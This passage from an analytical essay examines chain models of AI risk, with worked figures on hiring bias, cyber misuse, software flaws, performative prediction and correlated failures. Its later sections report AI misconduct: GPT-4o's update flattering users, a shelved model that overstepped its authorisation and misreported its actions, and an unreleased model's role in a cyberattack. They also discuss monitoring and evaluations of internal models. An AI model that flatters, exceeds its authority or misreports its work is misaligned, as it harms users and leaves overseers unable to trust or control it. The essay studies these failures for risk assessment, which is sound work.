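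Matsumoto and Ema advise firms to pick the controls that work well, cost little and are easy to run. But they don't estimate a probability for any link, so their diagram can't show which controls those are. The table below adds invented figures for one version of the scenario, bias against women. Most of the safeguards come from their list.

| Step | Question | Estimate | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
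| Source | Has the model learned to mark women down? | 50% likely | Balance the training data |
| Exposure | How many women apply each year? | 4,000 | Use the model for fewer vacancies |
| Event | How many of them would a biased model wrongly reject? | 5% | Remove gender from the inputs |
| Event | How often does the recruiter go along with a wrong rejection? | 80% | Tell recruiters about the model's weaknesses |
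| Harm | How many of those women would have got the job? | 25% | Let applicants ask for a second review |

The expected harm is 0.5 × 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 lost job offers a year. Balancing the data to lower the chance of bias from 50% to 30% would reduce the harm to 12 lost offers. If better-informed recruiters instead went along with 40% of wrong rejections rather than 80%, it would fall to 10. Doing both would reduce it to 6, preventing 14 lost offers. Adding the separate effects of the two safeguards would give 18, which is too high because each leaves less harm for the other to prevent.

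The figure of 20 is an average of two cases, since women lose 40 offers a year if the model is biased and none if it isn't. The company could find out which is true by sending the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. This test would cost little and might be worth more than either safeguard.

In Matsumoto and Ema's example, the company wants 70% of the applicants whom the model passes to receive a job offer. This accuracy figure leaves out everyone the model rejects, so it could stay at 70% even if the model turned away every qualified woman.

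### Quantitative models of frontier AI risk

Developers of frontier models mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes such capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and how well their targets are defended.

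Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to connect the two. They choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which they cut down to a representative few. For each one,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

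The modellers first estimate these four quantities without AI, largely from past cases. Experts then estimate what each would become if attackers had a model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the ranges to show how widely the total could vary.

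Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a badly wrong figure, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

In a companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven scenarios and lower in two: espionage by the most capable states, and ransomware attacks on large firms. (Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the attackers demand money to release them.)

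The two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. Nine of the 43 human experts whom the researchers approached took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts, supplied the estimates for the rest. The simulated experts' responses included the argument that AI tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker, which is a legitimate reason to expect less harm. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which alone lowers the average if the baseline range includes a few very large losses. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

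Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, and then look for evidence on that point. This use still depends on the quality of the experts' estimates, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the limits of such estimates for frontier AI as underexplored.

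An attack's chance of success usually depends on its own chain of steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the chances of the steps an attacker has to complete, but use a different formula where any one of several routes is enough. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If staff training halves the chance of tricking an employee, the total falls only to 19%. The same training would halve the attacker's chance of success if tricking an employee were the only way in.

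### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk that an AI system adds to what existing tools allow. It is especially important for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of releasing such models should be judged this way.

The answer depends on which existing tools the assessor has in mind. As Anterola and colleagues show, OpenAI's threshold for biological risk refers to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to a world "without generative AI". An assessor could also compare a new model with the models already on the market. These invented figures show how far the answers can diverge:

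| Best tool available | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Added since the last release | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | | |
| Model A | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Model B | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Model C | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Model D | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |

Under a rule that no release may add more than 1.5 points, all four models pass when each is compared with its predecessor, even though the chance of success has tripled. When each is compared with 2021, only model A passes.

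Each baseline suits a different decision. The developer of model D can't undo the release of the other three, so holding D back prevents only one point of added risk. A government deciding how much to spend on defences should look at all four points. The moving baseline has a weakness the fixed one avoids. If two firms are about to release equally capable models, each can say its own adds no risk because the other's will be available anyway, even though the firms could prevent the increase if both held back.

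*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing an open-weight model with closed ones at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow later, because nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can train away its protections. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block them. Open-weight models often look harmless in such comparisons because a more capable closed model is usually available already. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts them 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The framework adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

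Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline data on attacks carried out without AI will also become harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary operations.

Anterola and colleagues' own model of cybercrime depends heavily on its starting figure. They assume that worldwide losses without AI are $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide these losses among types of attack. For example, 80 million attempts to steal login details, with a 10% chance of success and a loss of $10,000 per success, account for $80 billion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to losses.

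The researchers guessed most of the inputs and present the result as an illustration. The result is proportional to the starting figure, so a baseline of $100 billion would give about $14 billion. Starting from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 would give only about $2.3 billion. That baseline is clearly too low for the whole world, but an assessor who wanted a small result could cite it as an official statistic.

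The model counts AI's help to attackers but not to defenders. Anterola and colleagues check how much this matters by assuming defenders' AI cancels some of the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing. Even if it cancelled all of that, about $18 billion of added harm would remain. But defenders can also use AI against attacks that would have happened anyway. If their AI prevented 12% of all losses, including the $500 billion expected without AI, total losses would be no higher than before. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about attackers' gains from AI, but it can't show whether AI makes cybercrime worse overall.

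### Software flaws found by AI

The same information about a software flaw can lead to benefit or harm. A defender can use it to get the flaw fixed, while an attacker can use it to *exploit* the flaw, for example to break into a computer.

| Step | Towards benefit | Towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A defender finds the flaw and reports it | An attacker finds it too, or learns of it from someone else |
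| Insight | The software's maintainers confirm that it is serious | The attacker works out how to use it |
| Action | The maintainers write a fix, and users install it | The attacker breaks into a computer without the fix |
| Outcome | A break-in that would have happened doesn't | Someone loses data, money or a service |

Benefit depends on more people than harm does. The finder has to report the flaw, the maintainers have to fix it and every user has to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one worthwhile target that hasn't installed it.

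Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% of the total had been fixed by then.

This share is a snapshot and can understate the final conversion rate. If maintainers take three months to fix a flaw and most of the reports arrived last month, the share will be low even if they eventually fix everything. To measure the rate, an assessor would take all the flaws reported in one month and check how many the maintainers had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days. The ledger also doesn't show how many users install the fixes, and a fix protects only those who do.

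Another count covers security flaws from every source. In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws therefore also doubled, from roughly 700 to about 1,400.

Harm has not necessarily doubled as a result. One flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a hundred in programs few people have installed. Attackers may not have exploited the newest flaws yet, and some break-ins go unnoticed. The count also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI, whether they struck before or after a fix was available, or whether somebody would have found the same flaws without AI.

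An assessor can't combine the two sources either. Multiplying 1.4% by the 4,866 flaws in Anthropic's ledger gives about 68, but this doesn't predict how many of them attackers will exploit. The 1.4% describes a different collection of flaws, and attackers may know much less about a flaw that has been reported only to the software's maintainers.

AI reduces harm on balance only if k × (1 − f) is less than 1, where f is the share of flaws that users are protected against in time because of AI, and k is the factor by which AI multiplies attackers' success with the remaining flaws.

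| Share protected in time | Increase in attackers' success that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04 times |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

If maintainers fix only 4% of flaws in time, even a small gain for attackers outweighs the benefit. But the table ignores that some flaws attract attackers more than others. Suppose attackers would exploit 14 out of 1,000 flaws. Maintainers who fix 40 at random will on average fix fewer than one of those 14, while maintainers who choose the right 40 will fix them all. When attackers exploit so few flaws, deciding which to fix first could matter more than finding another thousand.

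The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on which skills AI improves. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch AI in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but less clearly ahead at finding flaws. Better discovery helps both sides, whereas better exploitation mainly helps attackers, though maintainers can use a working exploit to check that a flaw is serious. In tests on a simulated company network, no model released before 2026 completed the whole 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. These results may not carry over to real companies, but they make it risky to assume that attackers will succeed only as often as before.

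### Novices in a laboratory

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, but in most laboratories a person still has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on biology tasks that require skills with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

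Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The result was very different for tasks done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies used different people and different tasks, so physical work may not explain the whole contrast. But together they are good evidence that people can have access to information without being able to act on it. Members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios had a similar problem, because they got far less information from the models than the models could provide.

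The laboratory result is only weak evidence that the models made no difference. There were only nine successes in all, so the data are compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated a modest benefit of about 1.4 times, but the uncertainty range for that estimate also includes no effect. The trial does count against a fourfold increase, which an assessor might have expected from the computer-based tasks.

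The general lesson should hold for later models, because a test of knowledge still doesn't measure what a person can do with it. The 5.2% figure will probably change, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones are far more capable. People are also getting better at using them, and Hong and colleagues note that tools for automating laboratory work could change the result. They warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international group of experts has since warned that improving models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This judgment about a trend is compatible with the trial's result.

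A new trial with current models would be the best way to update the figure, but it would need a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which is getting harder to maintain. Even in 2025, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools to study.

### Harm before anyone uses an output

Some harm occurs while developers are building a model. They collect personal data, contractors pay people to label disturbing material, and data centres use electricity and water. This harm occurs even if the developer later cancels the model and nobody benefits from it.

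Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that personal data are tied to a person's dignity and shouldn't be treated as ordinary goods. On this view, taking personal data without meaningful consent is wrong even if nobody ever looks at them. They argue that when people click "agree" in exchange for a free service, as many do, this reflects unequal power and poor understanding more than free choice.

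Their argument is strongest when people can't refuse to give a developer their data or don't know the developer has it, and weaker when they hand over data for a purpose they value. A bank customer benefits when the bank uses his payment history to stop a thief, so not every stored record should count as a harm. An assessor can distinguish these cases by asking whether the person knew about the collection, could have refused without losing something important, and got anything in return.

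Labelling data to protect one group can harm another. Labels on violent or abusive text can train a filter that spares users from seeing it, but people have to read the text to label it. Workers at Sama in Kenya were harmed this way. A value chain that starts with the user's question would include the filter's benefit but omit the harm to these workers.

A model uses energy both before launch and with every answer, whether or not anyone acts on the answer. How much of the resulting environmental damage to count depends on the decision being made. Suppose building a model does $50 million of damage and each answer does another 0.1 cents. If people ask 10 billion questions, the average damage is 0.6 cents per answer. If they ask only 100 million, it is about 50 cents. Someone deciding whether to ask one more question should count only the 0.1 cents, because the rest has already happened. A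 developer deciding whether to build the next model should count the damage from both building it and answering questions with it.

Averages per answer suit electricity use better than injuries. Dividing the harm to a few hundred labellers by 10 billion answers makes it look negligible, even though each labeller is harmed just as much. An assessor should therefore list harm to identifiable people separately.

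### Whether potential harm rises from data to decision

Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues also rate the risk at each step from the viewpoint of privacy engineering. They put raw data at low to medium risk, information that allows profiling at medium to high, and knowledge built into automated decisions at high. They don't measure these levels.

The idea is plausible for a single use of data, because each step makes the data easier to use against the person it describes. A list of places where a phone has been means little to most people. Once somebody works out from it that the phone's owner is having cancer treatment, the owner is more vulnerable, and a lender that refuses a loan for that reason causes actual harm.

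But Blackwell's theorem gives a reason to doubt that the *potential* for harm rises in the same way. A profile computed from a set of records is a garbling of them, so the records are at least as useful as the profile to an attacker who can process them. The chance that somebody without much skill will do harm does rise from step to step. A profile that combines several sources is an exception, because it can reveal something that none of them contains alone.

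Some data are also dangerous without any interpretation. A thief can use a stolen password immediately, and people whose fingerprint records are stolen can't change their fingerprints. In other cases a later step reduces the danger. A software flaw becomes less dangerous when users install a fix, and a recruiter can overrule a biased rejection.

The claim also confuses harm per person with total harm. In a hypothetical case, a company collects records without consent, sells profiles based on some of them, and supplies a lender that wrongly refuses some loans.

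| Step | People affected | Harm to each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: records taken | 1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Information: profiles sold | 50,000 | $10 | $500,000 |
| Action: loans wrongly refused | 100 | $3,000 | $300,000 |

The harm to each person rises at every step, as Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues would expect, but the total harm falls. With 1,000 wrong refusals instead of 100, the last step would have the largest total. To distinguish these cases, an assessor needs to know how many people are harmed and how badly, not just which step the harm belongs to.

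Where to put a safeguard also depends on these figures. A perfect check on the lender's decisions would prevent $300,000 of harm. Halving the number of records the company collects would prevent $900,000 if the later numbers fell in proportion. But that might also halve any good the company does with the records, while the check on loans would leave that benefit intact.

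## Testing whether a chain model fits the case

A chain model can have the right steps and accurate figures and still mislead, because it also depends on assumptions about how the steps behave. The assumptions are that acting on a prediction doesn't change the thing predicted, that a measure keeps its meaning once someone optimises it, that the assessor can list the AI system's uses, that different users' failures are largely independent, and that the system does only what people ask of it. Each assumption fails in some cases, usually with signs that an assessor can look for.

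### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. Such a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a map service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers fill it.

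Developers usually notice performativity as a fall in accuracy and respond by retraining the model on newer data. Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. In a hypothetical version of the loan case, 6% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted default adds 0.4 points to the actual default rate.

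| Model | Predicted default | Actual default |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| After one retraining | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| After two | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At 10% the prediction is correct on average, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. But four in every 100 borrowers now default because of the interest rates the bank charges them, and accuracy tests can't detect this. If each percentage point of predicted default instead added 1.2 points to the actual default rate, retraining would raise the prediction from 6% to 13% to 22%, and it would keep rising until the bank stopped lending.

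Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two terms describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss's minimum curvature, γ, is how sharply error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. The last term, β, is how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are equal in the loan example, so the distance shrinks whenever ε is below 1. When ε is 0.4, the gap to the stable 10% shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.64.

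If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature, so a developer can't simply check whether a frontier model satisfies the formula. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates stability in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

A model that retraining no longer changes can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under stronger conditions, stable models lie close to the most accurate ones, but this result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't help the four borrowers.

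A developer can also reduce error by *steering*, which means changing people's behaviour so that it becomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. With one choice of figures, a forecast of 75% heads is stable and correct. If the forecast is 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A video platform could similarly reduce its error by narrowing its viewers' tastes.

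When a model's predictions change the outcomes it is meant to predict, its accuracy may fall after each release, recover with retraining and then fall again. Other changes in the world can also reduce accuracy, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with detecting the part that a model's own predictions cause. The most direct test is to choose the action at random in a small share of cases. The bank could offer a random 2% of applicants the lowest rate whatever their score, and compare them with similar applicants who paid more. If 6% of the first group default and 10% of the second, the bank has found that higher rates cause some defaults, which it can prevent by charging less. If the action protects people, withholding it at random may be unethical. Introducing it at different times in different places is an alternative, but it gives weaker evidence.

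*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) offers a different fix, showing that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one converges in a broader class of problems. This suits a developer whose model keeps swinging back and forth, but a bank that used the method might only reach the harmful 10% sooner.

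### When a proxy becomes the target

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong, but people can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

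These invented scores show how that can happen. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer ranks higher once approval gets more than about 43% of the weight, even though neither answer has changed. Approval may still be a good guide on most other questions.

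OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But it judged their response by ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use, which were largely the kind of measure that training had already raised. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had no pre-launch test for it, so it relied on the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

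OpenAI's account is convincing about the order of events, because the company could see its own tests and had little reason to invent this failure. The account is less conclusive about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the approval signal. OpenAI itself calls the explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't report how many users acted on bad advice. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

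An assessor can suspect this problem when the measure that developers optimise improves while another that they don't optimise stays flat or gets worse. Detecting it this way requires a measure that developers don't optimise, and keeping one is also the best repair. That measure should play no part in training or staff rankings, and a bad result on it should be enough to stop a launch. Penda ranked its clinicians on how many of AI Consult's alerts they left unresolved, which made that rate a poor measure of care. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and says it will block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good. But if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on a new test, they will eventually be optimising for that test too and will need to replace it.

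### Uses nobody listed

Calculating the value of information requires a list of possible actions, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose chatbot. In the same account, OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and hadn't treated as a primary focus. A chain drawn in 2024 could easily have left out personal advice, the use where flattery matters most.

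In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call this variability *user entropy*. It covers how people phrase requests, interpret the answers and adapt a system to new purposes. They object that tests of models treat it as noise, even though it can determine whether a system succeeds in practice.

Leaving out the unlisted uses is the same as valuing them at zero, yet they can outweigh the listed uses even if they make up a small share of conversations. If 95% of conversations fall under listed uses worth an average of 10 cents each, the other 5% cancel that benefit if they do an average of $1.90 of harm each. A single conversation about a medicine or a lawsuit could do far more harm than that, or far more good. The assessor should report the $1.90 next to the total so that readers can judge how much the total depends on the unlisted uses.

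New kinds of use that keep turning up suggest that a list of uses is incomplete. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates how likely the next use is to be new. If an assessor sorts 10,000 conversations by purpose and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next conversation will be of an unseen kind is about 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The list is nearly complete if this figure shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The estimate depends on how finely the assessor divides the categories, and it doesn't account for later changes in what people want.

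The right fix depends on who controls the system. A shoe retailer can limit its chatbot to orders and returns, so that a short list of uses covers nearly everything. The same limit would destroy much of a general model's value. Its developer can instead estimate the value of each common use separately and take a new sample of conversations every few months. For the remaining uses, the developer has to rely on safeguards that work whatever the purpose, such as a cap on what an agent can spend or delete. Sampling also intrudes on privacy, because someone or something has to read private conversations.

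### Failures that happen together

An average describes many small, separate failures well and a shared failure badly. Take 1,000 institutions, each with a 1% chance that its AI system fails badly in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10, whether the institutions fail independently or all together. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from its average, is very different:

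- If they fail independently, it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.
- If they all fail together, it is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

Most real cases lie in between. If the correlation between any two institutions' failures is ρ, the figure for independent failures grows by a factor of √(1 + 999ρ).

| Correlation | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
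| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two institutions, but it more than triples the standard deviation.

The difference matters because institutions can often cover for each other. Suppose the working institutions can take over the clients of up to 50 failed ones. If failures are independent, the number of failed institutions almost never reaches 50, so every client gets served. If all 1,000 fail at once, none is left to take over, so no client gets served.

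A good safety record is also much weaker evidence of low risk when failures are shared. A fully shared system has a 99% chance of getting through any one year without a failure and a 90% chance of getting through ten. If failures at the 1,000 institutions are independent, a year with none is good evidence that the yearly risk is below about 0.3%. An assessor can conclude very little from the same year if failures are shared, because it counts as only one observation.

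OpenAI gave the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week a single default personality, so a fault in the GPT-4o update could reach a great many of them within days. Sharing one system also made the repair fast, because OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone in about 24 hours, whereas 1,000 institutions with separate systems would each have had to make their own repair. But a quick repair helps only if people can recover from what happened before it.

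Averages are even less informative about permanent losses. In another invented case, an AI system raises the growth of a firm's capital from 3% to 5% a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of bankruptcy. If bankrupt firms count as zero, average capital grows by 0.99 × 1.05 − 1, or about 4% a year. After 50 years, average capital is nearly seven times its starting value, compared with 4.4 times without the system, but about 395 of every 1,000 firms have gone bankrupt. If the bankruptcies are independent, the surviving firms could in principle compensate the others. But if all the firms depend on one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 39.5% chance that no firm survives to compensate the others.

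Assessors should look for a common supplier, model version or update date, and for errors that occur in the same week or on the same inputs. The best response is to report the chance and size of the worst case beside the average, and then reduce both. Some institutions can stay on an earlier version or use another developer's model, and a supplier can release updates in stages. Starting with 10 institutions limits the damage to those 10, but only if the fault appears at that stage and someone is measuring it. OpenAI's small test tried the update on a few users first, but its measures made the flattery look like a success. For irreversible losses, limiting their probability is safer than assigning them a value to weigh against the gains, because a large enough average gain will outweigh any rare loss in that calculation.

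### Harm from what the AI does

In the chains described so far, harm starts either when developers collect data, employ labellers and consume energy to build a product, or when somebody uses the finished product. An AI agent can also cause harm by doing something nobody asked it to do, even before the developer has any customers.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out more complex tasks without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that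 the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately.

A chain that starts with a sale would record the cancellation only as lost revenue, and would count the model's harm as zero because no customer ever used it. But a developer's own staff may use a model that it never sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Such a model can also harm outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later.

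This affects the choice developers now face about whether to release their most powerful models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who say many employees at the two companies no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, while others question whether to train new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

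The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no incident rates, so the article is better evidence that the debate is happening than of how large the danger is. Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but this does not limit what the model does on the company's own computers, where staff may give it more access than a customer would. An assessor can estimate that exposure like any other. If staff run 2 million tasks a year, the model exceeds its authority in one of every 100,000, and an average incident does $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year, even with no sales.

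The most useful sign that a chain model doesn't fit is a difference between an agent's report of its work and an independent record of what it did. When the two differ, an assessor who relies on the agent's report will get the wrong conversion rate at every later step. To repair the chain model, the assessor should start it at training and treat internal use as exposure. The developer can then reduce the risk by testing an AI model before letting staff use it, giving it no more access than a task needs, and keeping records that the AI can't alter.

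OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of everything the model does during a task, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. An evaluation before internal use can prevent harm that a pre-release test would come too late to stop. It helps only if the standard is strict and the model behaves the same way outside the test. The cancelled release is some evidence that OpenAI enforces its standards, since the company gave up a planned product because of them.

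### The case for keeping the chain

Defenders of chain models can answer that each of these problems is a reason to improve the chain. The loan example is a chain with a loop from the action back to the data, and it produces a definite result. The other cases need different additions.

| Problem | Addition to the chain | Figure the assessor now needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions change outcomes | A loop from the action back to the data | Change in the outcome for each point of prediction |
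| A proxy becomes the target | Separate steps for the proxy and the outcome | How often a better proxy score means a better outcome |
| Unlisted uses | A branch for everything else | Its share of use, and the average harm that would cancel the benefit |
| Shared failures | A link between users' separate chains | The correlation of their failures |
| Harm from the AI's conduct | A step for use before release | Number of internal tasks, and how often the model exceeds its authority |

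Drawing even a simple chain can show where evidence is missing. For the GPT-4o update, the chain would have run from a response to the user's approval, and from approval to a benefit to the user. OpenAI had plenty of evidence that users approved of the update but hardly any that their approval meant they benefited. Good test results made this gap easy to miss, but it would have been hard to overlook if the evidence had been listed beside each link.

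A plain chain is also easier to estimate. Five steps can have 20 one-way arrows between them, but a plain chain uses only four. An assessor who tried to estimate all 20 would have to guess most of them, and the result could be less reliable than a plain chain with four good estimates. It makes sense to add an arrow only when there is some sign that it matters.

This defence is sound for loops and links that somebody already suspects, but weaker for the rest, because a finished diagram looks complete even when it isn't. For example, the branch for unlisted uses shows that something is missing, but not what.

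An assessor can test the fit by giving each figure in the table a plausible bad value and checking whether the decision changes. If the bank would lend on the same terms whether 6% or 10% of borrowers defaulted, it can leave out the loop. If the decision changes, the assessor has to measure the figure. If nobody can measure it, the chain doesn't yet fit the case, and its total shouldn't settle the decision.

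### FRAME and evaluation at three levels

Many of the missing figures concern what people do with an AI system, so testing the model alone can't supply them. Schwartz and Waters propose to collect them through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. In its *testing sandbox*, thousands of people would work through realistic tasks with a commercial AI system. Software would record whether they use the AI, override it or go back to their old way of working, and the participants would describe what happened. A scripted chatbot session would run through the same tasks for comparison. A *metrics hub* would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much work people redid and which groups had to put in extra effort.

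The comparison between people and scripts is the best part of FRAME's design. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than real ones with the same medical chatbots, and FRAME would routinely show such gaps. It should also reveal uses that no developer listed, because participants are free to adapt or abandon the system.

Breaking results down by group also reveals differences that an average hides. Schwartz and Waters criticize reporting a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" without specifying for whom or under what conditions it holds. An 11% error rate could be the average of 10% for the 95% of users who write in a common language and 30% for everyone else.

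FRAME is less suited to rare and shared failures. If 3,000 sessions pass without a serious incident, the assessor can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Among 500 million weekly users, that rate would still mean 500,000 people. The sandbox also uses substitute tasks where the real ones would be risky, so participants have less to lose than someone with a real illness or debt. Its sponsors would also need a comparison group that works without AI, since developers in METR's study misjudged how much time they had saved.

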